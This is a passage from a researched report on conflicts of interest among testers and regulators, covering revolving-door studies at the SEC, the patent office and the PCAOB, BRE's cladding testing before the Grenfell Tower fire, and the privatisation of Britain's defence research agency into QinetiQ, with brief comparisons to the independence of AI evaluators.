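Sweet and Holder are two of many people who have left the board for audit firms, and scandals are weak evidence of how most of them behave. Economists have studied whether officials who later join the industry act differently while still in office. They start from two theories with opposite predictions.

Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, firms want to hire people who are well disposed towards them or have influence with former colleagues, so officials go easy on firms that might hire them. Under the human capital hypothesis, firms want people who understand the rules and can do difficult work. Officials who hope to be hired then have a reason to be strict, because they learn more and show more skill in a demanding case than in a lenient one.

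deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested the two theories on 336 SEC trial lawyers. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere. The researchers used three signs of toughness: the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

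Lawyers who left for law firms had won larger damages in the cases that included any, but they were no different from their colleagues on the other two measures. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers whose future firm ranked in the middle for this kind of work, those whose firm ranked higher than three-quarters of the others had cases with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. This supports the human capital hypothesis. There were also some signs of rent-seeking among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, but only on some measures.

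A study of patent examiners found the opposite. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examines officials at the US Patent and Trademark Office who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many leave after a few years for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications. The data cover more than a million decisions. The economist Paul Seabright writes in *Comment les cabinets d’avocats « capturent » l’octroi de brevets* that they span 2001 to 2015 and include more than 8,000 examiners.

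Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. If an examiner would normally grant 60 out of 100 applications, that means about 68 to 71 for the future employer. This could have had an innocent explanation, such as examiners liking firms that do good work and later choosing to join them, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for further signs:

- Examiners also granted 6.2 to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal district as the one that hired them, which were presumably places they might have worked.
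- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring, and weaker in recessions.
- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to find a job. Examiners who stayed were not.
- Other patents later cited the patents granted to a future employer 21 to 27% less often, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

The office assigns applications within each technical field roughly at random, so examiners could not simply pick strong applications from firms they liked. Together, these results are hard to explain unless examiners were somewhat lenient towards possible employers.

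Research on credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely a borrower is to repay, falls between the two. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, a 2016 study by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later joined. The difference was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary). Elisabeth Kempf found about the same favouritism in another group of analysts, but these analysts were also more accurate overall. Analysts work for private agencies, so the results may not apply to public officials.

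### Why the results differ

Kempf's finding suggests that both theories can be true of the same person. An official might do excellent work overall to impress the industry, but still be lenient in the few cases that involve a favourite employer. deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers with one another, so they measured general toughness. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's treatment of one firm with their treatment of other firms, which is a better way to find favouritism.

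The jobs of SEC lawyers and patent examiners also differ. A law firm that fights the SEC needs someone who knows how to build a strong case, and an SEC lawyer can demonstrate this only by building one. The company being charged is usually not the lawyer's future employer. Patent examiners deal directly and repeatedly with the firms that may hire them, and the firm's name and the examiner's appear together on the cover sheet of each official letter. One more generous patent decision is also unlikely to be noticed among thousands, while weak charges against a large company might be.

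Neither design shows everything a regulator would want to know. deHaan and colleagues could see only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to please an industry might do so earlier, by recommending no charges, and the SEC does not publish data on those decisions. The researchers looked for indirect signs of this in cases with heavy press coverage, where it would have been harder for the SEC to do nothing, and found none. Better lawyers may also win more and get better job offers, although the results held when the researchers controlled for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving. An average can also hide individual favours. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, has argued that this kind of study may not be suited to measuring the revolving door's subtler effects.

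The patent study is stronger evidence of bias, but it cannot show whether closing the revolving door would benefit the public. The prospect of a well-paid job may attract able people to the patent office and make them work harder there. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore warn against reading their results as a case for cooling-off periods. They found no evidence of explicit deals, but an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern.

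An AI tester, like a patent examiner, may be assessing the work of a future employer. But developers that hire people to attack their own models want those who find serious flaws, so a tester can impress a developer by breaking its safeguards. Favouritism seems more likely in judgements that don't impress employers, such as how alarming a result is or whether to publish it.

### What audit firms gain from hiring inspectors

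Researchers have also studied what happens at an audit firm after it hires former inspectors from the audit board. An early version of one study, described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires*, used LinkedIn profiles to find 104 people who had moved from inspection work at the board to senior jobs at the 11 largest audit firms. It also used the results of 2,361 inspections. Firms typically hired one such person in the 18 months after an inspection, and about one more if the inspection had gone much worse than average.

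*The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB* (Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera, 2022) found that firms that hired more former staff of the PCAOB, the US audit oversight board, went on to have fewer inspection deficiencies, but found no significant improvement in audit quality. The paper concludes that former inspectors know how to carry out and document an audit in a way that satisfies the board, which does not necessarily make the client's accounts more reliable.

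Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex (2024), in *Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Clients of firms that had hired former board staff had to correct their published accounts less often, and auditors' opinions on internal financial controls were more accurate for high-risk clients. According to George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024), auditors told the researchers that inspectors see many firms' methods and learn which ones work, while a partner who has spent a career at one firm knows only that firm's methods.

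The two studies measure quality differently, and no single measure captures all of it. Neither study can easily separate the effect of the new staff from the effects of other changes a firm makes after a bad inspection. A firm may hire inspectors, retrain its auditors and drop risky clients in the same year. Even if a firm changes nothing, an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a better one, by chance.

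Hendricks and his co-authors tried to rule out cheating by looking at timing. They reasoned that stolen information would improve results in the year of the hire, while training would take longer, and the improvement did come a year later. But this test would not have detected KPMG's scheme, because Sweet and Holder joined in 2015, too late to change most of the files, and the suspiciously good results came in 2016.

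A better inspection result can mean better audits, better paperwork, a leak or a more lenient inspector. In August 2026 the board reported that 8% of the Big Four audits it inspected were deficient, down from 20% a year earlier. KPMG had the highest rate, at 13%. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own association, treats the lower rates as meaningful progress. The CLS Blue Sky Blog is sceptical because continuing the earlier trend would have given 14 to 17%, and it puts the odds that chance explains the fall at about 1 in 14,000.

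By then the SEC under President Trump had replaced most of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. The blog suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings after firms complained, but describes this as speculation. The law keeps draft reports secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with the published ones.

### Leaked tests and biased judgement

The revolving door can cause two kinds of harm, leakage and bias. In leakage, the tested firm learns what the test contains, so an honest examiner gets a misleading result. In bias, the test stays secret but the examiner judges the result too kindly. The KPMG case was one of leakage. In its order, the SEC does not accuse the inspectors who visited KPMG of leniency, and Wada was working on a different firm's inspections when he leaked the first list. The patent study shows bias without leakage, since the applicants had no secret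 test to steal. Leakage and bias need different remedies, although the hope of a job can lead to either, as Wada's résumé suggests.

| Safeguard | Effect on leakage | Effect on bias |
|---|---|---|
| Showing test content only to staff who need it | Leaves fewer people who could leak it | None |
| Replacing tests after a leak or a departure | Makes the old knowledge less useful | None |
| Keeping staff off work that involves a past or likely future employer | Little, unless they also lose access to the files | Removes the chance to favour that employer |
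| Having a second person check the verdict | None | Catches leniency if the check is thorough |
| Cooling-off period before a new job | Gives knowledge time to go out of date | May weaken the temptation, but may also put off recruits |

A cooling-off period would have helped only partly. If Sweet had waited six months before joining KPMG, the 2015 inspection list would have lost most of its value, but the selection criteria would not have. The wait would not have prevented Wada's leaks, because he still worked at the board. Tighter control over who could see the lists might have stopped him, and the board did strengthen its data security afterwards. KPMG now locks its electronic workpapers within two business days of issuing an opinion, instead of 45 days. That would have stopped the 2016 scheme but not the 2017 one, because the 2017 audits were still unfinished.

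A second check works well only if the reviewer has enough time for it. Supervisors at the patent office must review every decision by a junior examiner, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe most of this review as a rubber stamp, because supervisors have their own cases and rejections slow their unit's work. Keeping staff away from former employers is also hard when most of the expertise comes from a few firms. More than 40% of the audit board's employees in November 2019 appeared to have worked for one of the Big Four, according to POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*.

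The SEC dealt with bias more strictly when it settled with KPMG. It required the firm to pay an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, and KPMG could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC's approval. The consultant had to agree not to work for KPMG in any other role until two years after the review ended. This removed the prospect of a job at KPMG, which the board's own inspectors had while they were inspecting the firm.

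## The privatised building laboratory and the Grenfell Tower fire

The inspectors who examined KPMG did not depend on the firm for their income, but Britain's main laboratory for testing cladding, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), took money from manufacturers to burn their products and report the results. The government sold BRE in 1997. On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The main fuel was cladding added during a recent refurbishment.

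The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, took seven years to establish how this had happened. Its *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that BRE's work on external walls had suffered from poor practice and a lack of scientific rigour since 1991. The state still owned BRE then, so the sale cannot explain everything that went wrong.

### From state laboratory to commercial tester

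The government set up the laboratory, now known as BRE, in 1921 to research and test building methods and products. From the early 1970s its fire specialists also investigated real fires. The government privatised BRE in March 1997, and its new owner was a non-profit foundation, now called the BRE Trust. BRE had no outside shareholders, but it had to earn its own income. Manufacturers paid it for tests and advice, councils hired it to investigate fires, and the government department responsible for building rules bought research from it under contracts lasting a few years each.

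BRE had a strong position in this market. Its staff had developed the main large-scale test for cladding, and at the time of the Grenfell Tower fire, BRE was the only laboratory in the country accredited to run it.

BRE also had close ties to the department. Brian Martin, a former building control officer, joined it in 1999 and was soon spending half his time on secondment to the department, where he worked on the official fire safety guidance. He did both jobs for nine years, then joined the department full-time and stayed in the role until after the fire. The inquiry could not tell whether anyone had recognised the risk that the department's interests would influence the advice it got from BRE.

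### What the cladding test measured

For decades the official guidance relied on a standard called Class 0, which a product earned by passing two tests on small samples. One test measured how far flames spread across the surface, and the other measured how much the material added to a fire. A panel with a thin aluminium face could reach Class 0 even if its core was a plastic that burned fiercely, and the tests showed little about how a complete wall would behave in a fire.

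The large-scale test, BS 8414, was meant to fill this gap. Technicians build two walls at right angles, at least eight metres high, and cover them with the whole cladding system: panels, insulation, fixings and any barriers in the gaps. The customer decides what goes into the system. The technicians then burn a stack of softwood in an opening two metres square at the foot of the main wall, to imitate a fire breaking out through a window.

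Sensors measure the temperature 2.5 metres and 5 metres above the opening. Timing starts when a lower sensor reads at least 200°C for 30 seconds. The system fails if, within the next 15 minutes, the temperature at an upper sensor, either on the outside of the wall or inside it, rises by more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds. The wood burns for half an hour, and the technicians then watch for another half hour. They record any collapse or burning debris, but there is no limit on either.

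A wall that passes can therefore still burn, as long as fire did not climb it too fast in the test. The limits themselves are hard to justify, because the BRE scientists who had helped to set them could not explain in any detail where the figures came from. The inquiry's impression was that the figures had emerged from discussion, with no specific data or calculations behind them.

### How manufacturers used a pass

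From its 2006 edition, the guidance offered two ways to build the outside wall of a block more than 18 metres high. A builder could follow set rules, which excluded most plastic insulation because it burned too easily, or use a complete system that had passed the large-scale test. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* describes the test as a backdoor route for plastic insulation. Plastic foam makers needed a pass to sell insulation for these buildings.

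The result applied only to the system on the rig. If a builder kept the insulation but changed the panels in front of it, nobody knew how the new combination would burn. Manufacturers sold insulation, not complete walls, so they had good reason to present a pass as a result for the insulation alone. Tony Baker, a BRE scientist, worried that the industry had not understood that a pass covered only the system tested. In 2013 he and a colleague stated this limit plainly in the published criteria, and BRE put the same wording in its reports on systems that had passed.

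Most designers saw a product's certificate before they saw the test report, if they saw the report at all. Certification bodies issued certificates to confirm that products met a standard, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry said these had become a "powerful marketing tool". The British Board of Agrément and Local Authority Building Control certified the main products in the case, and the inquiry found that neither had made sure its certificates were accurate and based on test evidence. A certificate could therefore present a test result that was correct for one wall as a general assurance about one product.

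### Celotex, Kingspan and the laboratory

Celotex made most of the insulation boards on Grenfell Tower. In 2013 it renamed an existing foam board RS5000 to break into the high-rise market, which Kingspan dominated. The Independent reports that the inquiry found this to be a "dishonest scheme" to mislead customers. In 2014 Celotex had BRE test a system containing RS5000 and two sets of fire-resistant boards, and the inquiry concluded that BRE was complicit. A wall built with RS5000 but without the extra boards would have been untested.

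This was BRE's second test for Celotex. The inquiry found weaknesses in how BRE ran these tests and kept its records, which left it open to manipulation by unscrupulous manufacturers. The records are important because the written description is the main evidence of what was on the wall once it has burned.

Senior BRE staff had also advised customers, including Kingspan and Celotex, on how best to meet the criteria. The inquiry panel believed this compromised the laboratory's "integrity and independence". It saw signs that BRE had sometimes put existing customers and its own standing in the industry ahead of rigour and public safety. It partly blamed the staff's behaviour on a lack of training. According to Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding*, the panel wrote that BRE had "sacrificed rigorous application of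 principle to its commercial interests".

A tester's advice can help a manufacturer understand why its wall failed and build a safer one. But advice on how to pass can improve the test result without improving the product, and a laboratory that has given such advice will find it awkward to fail the customer afterwards. AISI's advice to OpenAI creates a similar conflict, although OpenAI does not pay for AISI's tests.

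BRE responded briefly in public to the inquiry's findings, saying that it would be reviewing them, according to johansen.se's *Grenfell inquiry*, a repost of an article by the historian Shane Ewen. As witnesses, its staff had defended their work for the government more fully, arguing that BRE's job was to supply the facts and that the department had to decide what to do about them.

The manufacturers disputed their share of the blame. In a statement carried by Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report*, Kingspan admitted "wholly unacceptable historical failings" in part of its British insulation business. It argued that these had not caused the disaster, because the fire had spread mainly through cladding panels that Kingspan did not make. Campbell, in *Compliance, Criminality, and Climate Change Policy in the Grenfell Tower Fire*, criticises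 the inquiry for failing to distinguish properly between different kinds of rule-breaking by manufacturers. His objection mainly affects whether anyone should face serious criminal charges. It has less bearing on the 2014 test, which would have been misleading whether or not Celotex was legally guilty.

### What the laboratory told the government

BRE's work for the government had equally serious faults. In June 1999 a fire spread up the outside of Garnock Court, a 14-storey block in Scotland, and one resident died. The local council hired BRE to investigate. When BRE tested some of the surviving panels, they burned so fiercely that they put the equipment at risk, and BRE concluded that the panels had probably never met Class 0. It also suggested that the repairs use non-combustible materials wherever possible.

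BRE then sent the department a separate report on the fire. The text was almost the same as the first report to the council, but it left out the references to Class 0 and the suggestion about non-combustible materials. The inquiry thought someone had probably removed the references to Class 0 deliberately, but could not find out who or why.

Two years later, BRE ran the test that could have done most to prevent the Grenfell fire. Under a contract with the department, it built a wall covered in aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, the same general type that builders later fixed to Grenfell Tower. The wall exceeded the temperature limit within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the rig, and staff put the fire out.

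Sarah Colwell, who led the project for BRE, was shocked. She and her manager, Debbie Smith, told the inquiry it had been clear to them that such panels should not be used on tall buildings. Their 2002 report was much milder, and said that the product had met Class 0 but had been one of the worst performers in other tests, and that the guidance might need further consideration.

The department did not warn builders, find out how many towers already had the panels, or withdraw Class 0. It also did not publish the results, which came out only after the inquiry had begun. The inquiry found no evidence of a deliberate decision to ignore the danger. It thought officials had probably failed to understand what the results meant, then put them aside and forgotten them.

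In the same project, BRE tested 11 products that manufacturers were selling as Class 0, and seven failed to reach it. Neither BRE nor the department told the manufacturers or reported them to trading standards officers.

When BRE revised its handbook on cladding fires in 2003, it dropped an explicit warning about the limits of the small-scale tests. Martin, one of the handbook's two authors, denied that they had left it out to avoid upsetting the industry. The inquiry thought commercial considerations had probably played a part.

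### How the government limited the laboratory's work

The department also bought less advice than it needed. It paid BRE to monitor fires across the country and report any that exposed a fault in the building rules. The budget stayed at around £100,000 a year from 2006 to 2017, while costs rose. The contract allowed 28 days a year for preparing reports, and staff spent three-quarters of that time looking through the news for fires. This left about 15 minutes to write each report in a year with 200 of them, and about six minutes in a year with 500.

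BRE missed important fires as a result. In August 2010 a fire at Sudbury House, a London tower block, spread up the cladding. BRE's short summary, written from news reports, did not mention the cladding, although a video posted online that day showed flames climbing the outside of the building. The cladding panels turned out to have the same kind of plastic core as those on Grenfell Tower.

The department sometimes stopped BRE from finishing its work. In July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House in London killed six people and spread down the building as well as up. BRE had been investigating for less than four weeks when Martin, by then a full-time official, told it the department would need no more visits. David Crowder, a BRE investigator, was disappointed because he still did not understand how the fire had spread. But the inquiry found no formal record that BRE had objected, which it took as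 a sign that the laboratory lacked independence.

In 2012 the department went further and barred BRE from recommending policy changes in its fire reports unless officials asked for them. Crowder attributed this to the government's drive to cut regulation. As far as the inquiry knew, officials never asked for any recommendations. BRE knew that ministers did not want more rules and chose not to give them unwelcome advice.

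### Whether privatisation was to blame

Ewen argues that BRE stopped being a guardian of public safety when the government sold it. The sale made things worse because it left the laboratory dependent on fees from the companies whose products it judged, and because the department afterwards asked BRE for advice on a narrower range of fire safety questions. The inquiry concluded that the department had deprived itself of the full benefit of BRE's experience.

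But some of the most important mistakes were made before privatisation. In April 1991 fire spread up all 11 storeys of Knowsley Heights, a block near Liverpool with new plastic cladding. BRE, then still state-owned, investigated and blamed the lack of barriers in the gap behind the panels. Its report did not mention that the panels could burn. The inquiry thought that the investigators had probably confused Class 0 with non-combustible, a mistake that BRE repeated for years.

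The government also had a stake in BRE's findings. It had paid for the cladding at Knowsley Heights under a pilot scheme, and builders were fitting similar systems to other blocks. A handwritten note from the week after the fire records that the department's press office asked for the fire to be played down. There is no evidence that this request changed BRE's report, but it shows that a state laboratory can face pressure from its owner, as a private one can from its customers.

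BRE also did good work under public ownership. In 1994 Raymond Connolly, a BRE scientist, tested ten cladding systems at full scale and found that small-scale tests were an inadequate guide to the danger. But the department left Class 0 in the guidance. In December 1999 a committee of MPs recommended that all cladding should either be non-combustible or pass a large-scale test, and warned against waiting for a fire to kill many people before acting. The department added the large-scale test as an option and again kept Class 0.

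In 2000, another laboratory, Warringtonfire, gave officials further reason to doubt the standard. It ran the newer European tests on 35 products that met Class 0, and four fell below the European class that the department was about to treat as equivalent to Class 0. One reached only class E, the lowest class that requires a test. The department does not appear to have checked whether builders were using these four products widely.

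The manufacturers' deceptions would also have been dangerous with a state-owned BRE. Arconic, which made the panels on Grenfell Tower, sold them for riveting flat to a frame or for folding into trays, called cassettes, that hang on rails. Grenfell had cassettes. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) reports that a French laboratory tested both forms for Arconic in December 2004. From early 2005 Arconic had results showing that the cassettes burned too badly to earn a European class, but it kept quoting the riveted panels' much better rating for both.

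Arconic's sales representative in Britain complained in 2006 that the company was giving customers certificates for the wrong products. Arconic denies that it misled customers or certifiers. BRE's fees had little influence on this, because the tests took place in France and the British Board of Agrément issued the British certificate.

BRE's dependence on manufacturers is a good explanation for its conduct with Celotex and Kingspan, but a poor one for its weak warning about the 2001 test, because the department had paid for that work and would have been free to act on a blunt report. In its government work, BRE seems to have been too deferential to the department, which had once owned it and was by then a major customer.

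Competition does not explain BRE's conduct well either. No other British laboratory was accredited for the large-scale test, so BRE could probably have been stricter without losing much of this business, yet it still tried to please its customers.

Privatisation therefore contributed to the fire but was not enough to cause it alone. The inquiry declined to name any single cause. If BRE had remained public, its staff would have had less reason to help Celotex, but officials could still have ignored the 2001 test, and Arconic could still have hidden its own test results. A fairer comparison would be with a laboratory that the state kept. Britain's sale of its defence research allows a partial comparison, because some functions stayed public.

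### The reforms since the fire

The government changed some of the rules before the inquiry finished. It banned panels with ordinary polyethylene cores from the outside walls of buildings of any height, and nearly all combustible materials from those of buildings over 18 metres. It also began setting up a national regulator for construction products.

The inquiry called for a more thorough change, with a single construction regulator answering to one minister, as Building's *Construction's day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry* reports. The regulator would take over product testing and certification, among many other jobs. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings* (2024) describes this as, in effect, replacing private certification with state certification. The inquiry also wanted manufacturers to give the regulator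 the full testing history of any product they asked it to certify. This would have made it much harder for Arconic to quote one test result without disclosing another.

In February 2025 the government accepted the inquiry's findings and promised to act on all 58 recommendations, 49 in full and nine in principle. It agreed to create the single regulator but refused to let it test or certify products, because it said this would create a new conflict of interest. A regulator that had certified a panel might be slow to admit later that the panel was dangerous. The department kept Class 0 for a long time, which suggests that this fear is reasonable. But the refusal leaves testing and certification with organisations that manufacturers pay, an arrangement the inquiry had wanted to end.

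In a consultation paper published the same month, the government responded by proposing stricter oversight of the companies that test and certify construction products. It set out its plans for the single regulator in December 2025. In January 2026 it moved the Building Safety Regulator, which oversees the construction of high-rise blocks, out of the Health and Safety Executive and into a separate body, as a step towards the single regulator.

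Closer supervision could catch poor records and staff who coach their customers, but it would not remove the laboratories' financial incentive to please manufacturers. The same problem arises when AI developers pay for their own testing. The regulator will also need enough fire specialists of its own to recognise a bad test, and ministers willing to act when it finds one.

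## British defence research: what was sold and what the state kept

The Ministry of Defence divided its research agency in two before selling any of it. It kept about a quarter of the staff, including scientists who could advise it on what to buy, and turned the rest into a company, QinetiQ. QinetiQ also took over the ministry's weapons-testing ranges, so the ministry now pays a private firm to run tests that its own staff used to do.

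### How the ministry divided the agency

The Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA), which had more than 12,000 staff, did research for the Ministry of Defence, advised it on buying equipment and tested that equipment. The National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, traces the sale to a shortage of money. The ministry's research budget fell by more than 40% in real terms between 1992 and 1998, to less than £500 million, and DERA struggled to maintain its range of expertise.

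In 1997 DERA's managers recommended either franchising its work to university-run laboratories or bringing in private investors. They pointed out that only private investment would raise much money for the government. According to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report*, MPs' follow-up to the audit, the managers did not mention that it might also make them rich. The ministry accepted their case for private investment without an independent check.

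The ministry first planned to privatise almost everything. It dropped that plan in May 1999, mainly because the US Department of Defense was worried about privatising sensitive work, such as DERA's collaboration with foreign laboratories. A revised plan, Core Competence, would keep about a quarter of the staff in government. The Commons Defence Committee warned that the risks of this plan far outweighed the benefits (Public Finance, *MPs slam revised plans for defence research sell-off*, 2000), but the ministry went ahead with it.

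Ministers had two main reasons for keeping work in government. Some of it, such as the chemical and biological defence work at Porton Down, was too sensitive to sell. Other work had to stay because the ministry needed advice from people with no commercial interest. This work included keeping an overview of defence science, managing the research programme and working with allies. The ministry also kept most of the Centre for Defence Analysis and the Defence Radiological Protection Service. In July 2000 Baroness Symons, the procurement minister, told the House of Lords that just under 3,000 staff would remain in government (Hansard, 2000).

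DERA split on 1 July 2001. The part the state kept became the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which had 3,037 staff the following January (Hansard, 2002). The other 9,000 or so staff went to QinetiQ.

The test ranges, which needed heavy investment by then, went to QinetiQ without a competition, although the National Audit Office describes them as critically important to Britain's ability to buy defence equipment. The ministry therefore gave up direct control of the facilities for testing weapons, but it kept people who could advise it on them.

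The split also alarmed defence manufacturers. They had given DERA technical information for years, often without keeping good records, because they thought of the agency as part of the ministry. Now most of DERA was about to become their competitor. The ministry and DERA's managers sorted through some 148,000 records to decide which ones QinetiQ could keep. QinetiQ could keep manufacturers' information only if it needed it for continuing work for the ministry.

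The audit went further than the law required, and nobody had challenged it in court by 2007. But the ministry did most of it in about eight months, and manufacturers complained that the descriptions of their material were often too vague to check. AI developers would have a similar worry if they had shown the design of their safeguards to a testing body that a government later sold.

### The sale to Carlyle and the flotation

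The ministry had hoped to float QinetiQ on the stock market quickly, but in January 2002 it decided that the market was too weak and the company too new. It chose instead to sell a minority stake to an investor who would prepare QinetiQ for a later flotation. Sir John Egan, the company's chairman, wanted to improve the business in public ownership first. But the government's spending plans already included £250 million from the sale, and the Treasury would credit the ministry with it only if the sale was complete by the end of March 2003. The ministry completed the sale a month before that deadline.

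The ministry began with 16 interested bidders and ended with one acceptable offer, from the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm (one that buys stakes in companies to sell them later at a profit). In September 2002 it named Carlyle as its preferred bidder, at a price that valued QinetiQ at £374 million. But the ministry had not yet settled the company's pension deficit or the terms of its largest contract, to run the test ranges. Carlyle used both to negotiate the valuation down to £319 million.

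The contract accounted for £30 million of this reduction. Carlyle argued that the contract would bring in less than its bid had assumed. But the calculation included only the guaranteed payments for running the ranges, not the fees for individual tests, which the ministry had forecast at £50 million to £60 million a year. The National Audit Office concluded that the ministry had not fully understood the contract's commercial value. The ministry and its bank, UBS Warburg, rejected this. Because the ministry was selling only 37.5% of the company, the £30 million reduction cost taxpayers about £11 million.

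QinetiQ then grew quickly, mainly by buying American companies. In February 2006 the flotation valued its shares at £1.3 billion, including £150 million of new money, compared with £125 million three years earlier. The audit office's figures show how unevenly investors benefited:

| Investor | Stake in 2003 | Value at flotation | Value per £1 invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most senior managers | £0.54 million | £107.5 million | £200 |
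| Next 245 managers | £0.45 million | £65.3 million | £145 |
| Staff investment scheme | £4.6 million | £41.0 million | £9 |
| Ministry of Defence | £78.1 million | £689.9 million | £9 |
| Carlyle | £42.3 million | £374.2 million | £9 |

The managers did so much better partly because they bought only ordinary shares, which rise and fall with the company's value. The ministry and Carlyle held nine-tenths of their investment in safer preference shares, which paid a fixed 9% a year. The managers also received extra shares if the value of the other investors' stakes more than tripled, and the top ten received more again if it more than quadrupled. These bonuses raised the top ten's share of the company from 3.9% to 9.18%. Without them, each £1 would have become about

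£200 × 3.9 ÷ 9.18 ≈ £85

The bonuses therefore more than doubled the ten managers' gains, but the managers would have become rich without them. Sir John Chisholm, who had run DERA and then QinetiQ, invested about £130,000 and held shares worth £26 million at the flotation.

The Public Accounts Committee accused the managers of profiteering. The managers had negotiated their own incentives with Carlyle while it was still competing with another bidder, and had not told the ministry about this conflict of interest. Chisholm had also proposed how to divide the shares among the managers, including himself. The audit office thought smaller rewards could have produced similar growth. The ministry and QinetiQ replied that the rewards depended on growth that also benefited taxpayers, and that a less generous scheme might have produced less growth. Chisholm told the auditors that he had warned about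 the risk of managers making very large sums.

By November 2007 the sale had raised £576 million after the ministry's costs, and the ministry still held shares worth £235 million. The committee thought the ministry could have received £90 million more if it had sold Carlyle slightly fewer shares, set aside half as much of the company for staff and managers, and not rewarded senior managers for the general rise in the stock market.

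The Ministry of Defence (2008) called the figure "pure speculation". Butler (2008), in *Not a scandal but a textbook success*, argued that the MPs were financially naive. An extra £90 million would have added about 11% to the total. Part of the estimate depends on hindsight, because nobody knew in 2002 how far the market would recover. But the managers' conflict of interest was foreseeable. The ministry relied on their advice about whether to bring in private investors, and later about which bidder to choose, even though the outcome could make them rich.

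### How the ministry went on buying tests

The ministry signed its contract for the test ranges, the Long Term Partnering Agreement, on the day it completed the sale to Carlyle. The 25-year contract was worth up to £5.6 billion to QinetiQ.

The new contract corrected a serious fault in how the ministry paid for testing. Previously, each team that wanted a test had to pay part of the fixed cost of running all the ranges. This made tests so expensive that teams avoided them, and the ranges fell into disrepair. Under the new contract, the ministry paid the fixed costs centrally, and each team paid only the direct cost of its own test. The contract also planned for £136 million of investment and reorganisation in the first five years. A public agency could presumably have adopted the same pricing without a sale, although private money may have made the investment easier.

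The price was harder to control. The two sides had to renegotiate it every five years and agree a minimum reduction, but the committee found in 2008 that no other supplier could do the work, so the ministry could not threaten to go elsewhere. From the tenth year, QinetiQ could also end the contract if it disliked the new price. The audit office advised the ministry to estimate what the tests should cost using QinetiQ's past performance and the prices foreign governments paid.

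In May 2025 the ministry extended QinetiQ's contract to 2033, at a cost of £1.54 billion for the extra five years, according to QinetiQ's *LTPA extension worth £1.54 billion to modernise test & evaluation* (2025). *£1.5 billion contract with QinetiQ for test and evaluation services*, an announcement by DE&S, the ministry's procurement arm, describes the 16 ranges and test facilities as the ministry's own. The ministry could in principle hire another company to run them, but many of the people who know how to do so work for QinetiQ, and a rival would have to recruit them or train others.

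QinetiQ has also begun using the contract to help drone makers. *QinetiQ launches 'Droneworks' and plans complex UAS jamming testing* (Barton) describes a service that solves engineering problems for them and provides specialist assessment. QinetiQ could therefore face the same conflict as BRE, which tested products after advising their makers.

### The rules for advising and supplying the same customer

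QinetiQ had less reason than BRE to please manufacturers, because the Ministry of Defence still provided 57% of its revenue in 2006. The danger was that QinetiQ would become a manufacturer itself. If it advised the ministry on which radar to buy while wanting to sell its own, it would have a reason to criticise competitors' radars.

The ministry tried to prevent this with a set of rules called the Compliance Regime. QinetiQ had to report any potential conflict of interest in contracts it was advising or bidding on. It then had to propose a firewall, which usually meant putting advisers and bidders in separate teams with separate computer systems and files. The ministry had to approve each proposal. If a firewall would not be enough and the ministry had no other source of independent advice, it could make QinetiQ withdraw its bid.

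The ministry backed these rules with limits on who could own QinetiQ and what it could sell. Defence manufacturers could not become its strategic partner. At the flotation, the ministry gained the power to make any shareholder with a serious conflict of interest cut its holding to less than 10%. The ministry also held a special share, which let it enforce the Compliance Regime and veto deals that would give someone unacceptable influence over the company. Until April 2008, QinetiQ could not take on defence manufacturing work.

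Between June 2001 and June 2006 QinetiQ reported more than 310 potential conflicts. The ministry required a firewall in 43% of cases, or about 133, and decided that another 36% were not real conflicts. QinetiQ dropped the work in the remaining 21%, about 65 cases, so it seems to have lost some business because of the rules. The National Audit Office concluded in 2007 that the rules appeared to be working as intended.

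These figures exclude any conflicts that QinetiQ failed to report, and they do not show whether staff on opposite sides of a firewall kept apart. A committee of QinetiQ's own board oversaw the firewalls, and a ministry official could observe the committee, but nobody independent inspected them. The ministry thought that its frequent dealings with the company, its legal powers and QinetiQ's concern for its reputation were sufficient safeguards, but in September 2006 it asked its internal auditors to examine the system.

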